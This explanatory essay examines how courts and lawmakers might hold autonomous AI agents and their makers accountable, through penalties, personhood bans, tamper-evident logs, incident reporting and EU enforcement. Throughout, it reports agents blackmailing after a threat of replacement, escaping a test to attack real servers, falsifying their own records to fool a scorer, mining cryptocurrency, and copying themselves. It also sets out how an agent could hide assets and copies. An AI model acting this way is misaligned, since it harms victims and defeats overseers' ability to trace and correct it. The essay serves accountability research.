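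A **fine** deters a system only if the expected fine is larger than the gain. Suppose an AI company has $100,000 and could make $20,000 by using a stranger's servers. There is a 30% chance that a court will find out and fine it $90,000:

0.3 × $90,000 = $27,000

Obeying the law is the better choice. But if the company first moves all but $20,000 to a sister company, the court can collect at most $20,000. The expected fine is then $6,000, and the crime is profitable.

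*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario imagined by Hoel and Aguirre, in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group goes to court, moves assets to its other companies and sets up new ones to hold them. Human criminals use the same tactics, but they have less time and fewer accomplices they can trust.

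A fine also does not deter a system that will have no use for money by the time it has to pay. For example, an agent whose task ends tonight loses nothing if a court fines it next year, much as an agent that has finished its work has no reason to resist shutdown.

**Confiscation**, unlike a fine, can work without deterring anyone. If a court takes an agent's servers and payment card, the agent can do less damage, whatever its goals. The victim may also get some money. Brensing quotes Hadfield and Koh, who argue that agents could answer lawsuits in their own name only if they had assets that a court could seize.

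The difficulty is finding the AI's assets. A court can freeze a bank account or order a cloud provider to hand over a machine, but it can't take back a stolen password, since the agent may have given it to others. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI regained control of the company's systems with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. A drive to acquire resources makes the problem worse, because an agent that expects confiscation has good reason to spread its resources around before anyone searches for them.

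**Deletion** may not hurt Omohundro's agent, though it seems the most serious penalty for a system that preserves itself, because the agent wants to keep running only to pursue its goal. The agent with 90 units of utility still to earn would lose all 90 if deletion ended its work, but nothing if a copy on another server could finish the work and the goal counted the copy's results. Deletion would still threaten an agent whose goal counted only what it did itself.

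Even finding every copy may be impossible. Deletion would be hard to impose on a system spread across several jurisdictions, according to an early article on robots and the law (Future of Life Institute, 2016). A court could instead order the developer to withdraw the whole model. That would stop the copies under the developer's control, but it would also shut down agents working for thousands of customers who had nothing to do with the crime. Storing the system without running it would be wiser than erasing it, because investigators may need it to find out what went wrong.

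The threat of deletion can also make an AI's behaviour worse. In the 2025 experiments, most of the blackmail followed a threat of replacement. A person on trial for his life might also be tempted to blackmail the judge, but an AI may be able to run copies of itself elsewhere.

A court could instead order engineers to **change the system's goals**. This would fix the problem if the engineers knew how to do it. A system that protects its goals, as Omohundro expected, would strongly resist. A self-modifying system might also change itself first. Just as Omohundro's system might give itself a desire for revenge, it could make itself indifferent to fines and tell the courts that fining it was pointless.

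An AI's goals may also shift by accident, as Salib expects. A court might then punish a version that has different goals from the one that did the harm and no reason to learn from the punishment.

These penalties therefore work best on an AI that stays in one place, has a long-term use for its property, and can't easily copy itself or rewrite its goals. Such an AI is a well-contained system with a known owner, who can already be ordered to pay, hand over the servers or switch the system off, so legal personhood adds little. For example, OpenAI stopped using its research model on 25 July without any legal action against the model itself.

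### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have pre-emptively ruled out legal personhood for AI. Liebman records that Idaho's statute bars granting personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. Both legislatures were reacting largely to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. The Idaho bill's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and a tree that owned itself.

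The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had passed or considered such laws by June. It listed North Dakota as having a ban, but Liebman shows that the legislature removed the ban before passing the bill, leaving only a general definition of "person". The article also listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy records that it became law on 28 April.

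| State | What the measure does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI | In force since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state's laws, without a ban on granting personhood | In force since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | In force since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Enacted in April 2026 |
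| Oklahoma | Would forbid granting personhood to AI | Passed the House 94 to 2, with no Senate vote recorded by 21 April 2026 |
| Ohio | Would bar AI from owning property, leading a business or bearing liability | In a House committee when last recorded |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

The Oklahoma entry is based on LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026), and the Kentucky entry on James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Similar bills were pending in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June.

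Supporters of the newer bills to ban AI personhood worry mainly about accountability. Thad Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's, wants courts to say that a human broke the law, "not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bans do prevent a developer from hiding behind an AI by telling the victim to sue it, but they don't make any particular human liable. California's rule against blaming an AI's autonomy helps victims more, although it doesn't address personhood.

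Most of the bans also leave Bayern's route open. Markovic points out that a company run by software is still an ordinary company, and companies remain legal persons everywhere. Ohio's bill, however, would stop an AI from leading a business. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, says it would also hold users liable, which would partly solve the problem of having no human to hold responsible.

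Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, objects that these laws settle the question permanently although the science of AI consciousness is unsettled. He suggests that they expire after ten years unless lawmakers renew them. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statute at any time. But an expiry date would force lawmakers to reconsider the laws, and it would do little harm in the meantime.

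The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, discussed legal personality for AI in its July 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*, but made no proposals. The paper described legal personality as a radical option for cases where no person would otherwise be liable, and warned that developers might use it to shield themselves from liability. The commission thought current systems were probably not advanced enough to justify the change, but were developing fast enough to make it worth discussing now.

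Hoel and Aguirre would rather regulate companies than define what counts as a person. They want every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. The rule would cover an AI-run company wherever its software was, as long as the company did business in a place with the rule. They admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to fill this role. Someone who signs a form once a year and has never dealt with the agent could go to prison if something went wrong, despite having no real control over it.

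## Tracing an AI's conduct and imposing duties before harm occurs

A rule that holds a human accountable for an AI works only if investigators can trace the AI to that human. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it, so it had no one to sue until OpenAI linked its own tests to the break-in.

The retired teacher would start with even less, because she has only an empty disk. To sue for negligence, she has to find out which company made the careless decision. To have a court treat the agent like an employee, she has to show whom it was working for and what job it was doing. For a product claim, she has to establish which version ran and that it was already defective when sold. Even under strict liability, she has to identify a defendant. A prosecutor needs the most information, because they have to prove what a particular person knew.

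It also matters who gave the agent its instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge or consent. A log showing only that the owner's agent deleted the server would point to the wrong person.

### What a usable record contains

A record that could settle the teacher's case would need at least four kinds of entry.

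| Entry | Ticket agent's record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the task | The ticket company's operations manager, at 6 p.m. | Whether the agent was doing the company's work |
| Which permissions it had | A payment card and the company's own servers, until midnight | Whether it exceeded them by logging in to the teacher's machine |
| Which version ran | The developer's March release, then each rewritten version | Whether the agent could already remove its ownership check when the developer sold it |
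| What it did and changed | Removed the check at 8.40, found a password at 8.52, erased the disk at 8.55 | What caused the loss and which precaution would have prevented it |

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials for the first two entries. One links the agent to an accountable owner, and another states what the agent may do and during what period. In the paper's example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a fixed period. If the agent tried to trade $60,000, or traded a day after the period ended, anyone who checked the credential could see that she had not authorised it.

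Most agents carry nothing like this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's observation that the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents is missing. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for agents, whose priorities include identity and authorisation.

Someone also has to keep records of what an AI does and let others read them. Anthropic learned of the break-ins by its own models only because it had kept records of old test runs. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asked OpenAI to release its agents' full records for independent research, and that OpenAI had not publicly agreed.

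### Versions and false entries

Engineers can check which version of a program ran by computing a fingerprint, or hash, from its files. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. If the ticket agent rewrites itself nine times in an evening, the version number on the licence won't identify the program that erased the disk. The company would need to record a fingerprint and save a copy after every change.

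Fingerprints can protect the log too, if each one also covers the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the function that computes fingerprints, and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry. If the agent later alters the fifth entry, the fingerprints from the fifth onwards no longer match. The agent could recompute them all, so someone else must hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. This method detects changes made to an entry after it was written, but not entries that were false from the start.

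Some of the July agents wrote false entries, apparently as small tests. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records (roughly 7%), Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that an agent had done something other than what its record showed. Their search missed several cases that they found by other means, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their records.

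The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw none that wrote about fooling people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a court would have to rely on the same records. An agent whose success depends on passing a check has a reason to falsify whatever is checked. The July agents seemed uninterested in changing their written reasoning, so investigators had a second account of what they were doing. A model that expected people to read its reasoning might not leave such an account.

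The best protection is to keep the record where the agent can't reach it and compare it with records that other people keep. This is how Alibaba's team caught its agent ROME mining cryptocurrency. The teacher's lawyers could compare the ticket agent's log with the cloud provider's bill and her machine's login history, and the agent would have to falsify all three consistently to hide what it did.

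### Systems with no identifiable operator

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes three ways an AI may become untraceable to its maker. An owner may lose track of an unlabeled AI. An AI may create another that carries no information about its parent. Or someone may make an AI untraceable on purpose, perhaps giving it an anonymous cryptocurrency address so that it can pay its own bills. A rule requiring labels would help when owners are careless, but people trying to escape liability will ignore it.

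Even when every agent has a known owner, the harm may not be explained by any owner's choices. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms where thousands of agents interact and learn strategies from each other. It suggests examining the platform's operator, who decided to let them interact without moderation. This seems sensible, since the operator is at least easy to identify.

An agent that can copy itself is much harder to trace. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts at 11 simplified tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had succeeded in more than 60%. The wider set of tests includes passing the identity checks that financial services require. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing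 a copy and keeping it running. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Success rates have since risen quickly. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a computer and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

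The Claude and GPT models copied an openly released model rather than themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some smaller open models did copy themselves, the best of them in 33% of runs, and their copies could make further copies. The target computers were easy to enter and had no defences, so the results show what models can do under favourable conditions. They don't show how often a model would try this without instructions.

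*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread covertly, because running one takes so much computing power. It adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

A copy also needs computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent able to earn money and buy its own computing would no longer be closely tied to any one user. Little evidence yet shows that agents can support themselves honestly. The blog samiopenlife (2026), written in the voice of an AI agent trying to cover its own costs, reports spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days. This is one anecdote, and an agent that uses other people's machines, as ROME and the July agents did, does not have to earn anything.

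A system can also run unnoticed inside a well-known company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without any person's knowledge, and may have had a motive to do so. A victim could sue a company with the money to pay damages, but nobody at the company would know there was anything to record or switch off.

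### Which duties are binding

Lawmakers and officials have proposed several duties that would apply before anyone is hurt. Only two of the measures below were binding law by early December 2026.

| Measure | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models, and report serious incidents | Binding, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
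| White House commitments | Hire auditors and set up safety teams and controls | Voluntary |
| White House task force's demand | Disclose incidents immediately | Consequences unspecified |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut models down, report incidents and preserve records | Bill in the House |
| AI AGENT Act | Register providers of consumer agents and keep auditable records | Bill in a Senate committee |

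**Incident reporting.** SB 53 requires developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

The law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which might fit the falsified records. But it excludes tests designed to produce such deception, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the July agents' small experiments showed such a risk.

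A deadline that starts with discovery also gives companies some reason not to look. In September Google disclosed incidents from May, and if it had found them only a few days before disclosing them, it would have met a 15-day deadline. Anthropic searched stored records in July, and a duty to do so regularly would remove much of the incentive not to look.

On 9 October the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", Eastland reports. It did not specify what would happen if they failed to. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

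Leniency can encourage people to report mistakes. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty, and regulators learn of near misses they would otherwise never hear about. This leniency is fair to victims as long as it covers only regulators' penalties and victims can still sue.

**Registration.** Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act* in June and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack. The bill would have the FTC keep a registry of trusted agents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, and agents would have to keep real-time auditable records. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions.

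These are close to the records the teacher needs, but the bill is about agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers on online platforms. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that keeps a ticket company's servers running, or OpenAI's test agents. It also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend risky uses and shut a model down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. Companies that refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day.

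The companies would also have to preserve model weights and telemetry, the automatic record of what a system did, because shutting a model down can hinder an investigation. OpenAI had withdrawn its research model by the time Wijk and colleagues arrived, so they could not test how it behaved.

A company with a duty to shut down an AI agent may still be unable to do so. The company has to know which agents are running, and the switch has to be somewhere the agent can't alter it. Even then, a developer's switch can't stop a copy on somebody else's computer.

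**Outside audits.** *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September. The commitment set no dates. In December the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to form internal teams to monitor safety and to publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

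The auditors have no deadline. The terms an auditor works under matter as much as the hiring date. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues many records, but under terms it had helped set. An auditor who depends on the company for access and future work has some reason to accept such terms.

### The EU's rules and its two inquiries

The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among these risks. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* lists adversarial testing, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents among these providers' duties.

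The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". A company outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

An EU evaluator can get much more access than the outsiders who visited OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases, if there appears to be a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

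Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before these enforcement powers took effect (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said such requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

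Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and might open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organisations.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

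The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the agents' accidental escape onto real servers fits that description poorly. The Act defines such testing as something a company does outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had meant its test environment to be sealed.

The Commission has a better argument about models that were already on the market. A small minority of the July agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the public could already use a version of that model. A provider's duty to assess the risks of a marketed model does not obviously stop when the provider tests the model again. If a court accepted this argument but applied the exemption to the research model, the Act would cover only a small part of the attack. Lawmakers could close that gap by requiring developers to contain dangerous tests, without regulating the rest of their research.

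### Cost, privacy and operators who stay hidden

Keeping records of an AI's rewrites can be cheap. A model with 122 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 244 gigabytes. Saving a complete copy after each of 100 rewrites would take 24.4 terabytes and cost about $490 a month, assuming a monthly price of $20 per terabyte. If most rewrites alter only a small part of the system, the company can save just the changes and pay far less.

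Reading the records is more expensive. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues could not check everything, even with about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. A leading developer can easily afford that, but a start-up may not be able to. Regulators also have limited capacity. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Independent experts are scarce too. Wijk, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, also sits on the European Commission's scientific panel, which held a special meeting on loss of control in October. If the Commission wanted him to evaluate an OpenAI model, it would have to consider any recent contractual relationship he had with the company.

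Privacy is a stronger objection, because a full record of a personal agent's actions could include its owner's emails, purchases and medical appointments. Warner's bill would require auditable records while restricting what providers may do with users' data, and the two aims could conflict. Number plates are a useful model because strangers can see them but only certain authorities can look up the owner. An agent could show a registration number to every site it visits, while the provider kept the detailed log sealed unless a court asked for it.

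Voluntary commitments are easier to change than laws. Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate autonomously, but Air and colleagues report that its 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. The companies may have had good reasons, but they made these changes while their models were rapidly getting better at copying themselves.

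All these duties also work best on companies that regulators can already find. The AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The best self-copying open model in Air and colleagues' tests ran on a single data-centre chip. A hobbyist could run a similar model, and its developer could not switch off the hobbyist's copy.

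An agent that pays for its computing has to deal with cloud providers and payment companies, which could require a named person to answer for each account. But AISI's tests suggest that models are getting better at the steps needed to obtain computing power, and tracing an agent on a stolen machine would lead investigators to an innocent customer. The cloud provider could still switch off the machine, but unless investigators found whoever had launched the agent, its victims would have to rely on their own insurance or a public compensation fund.
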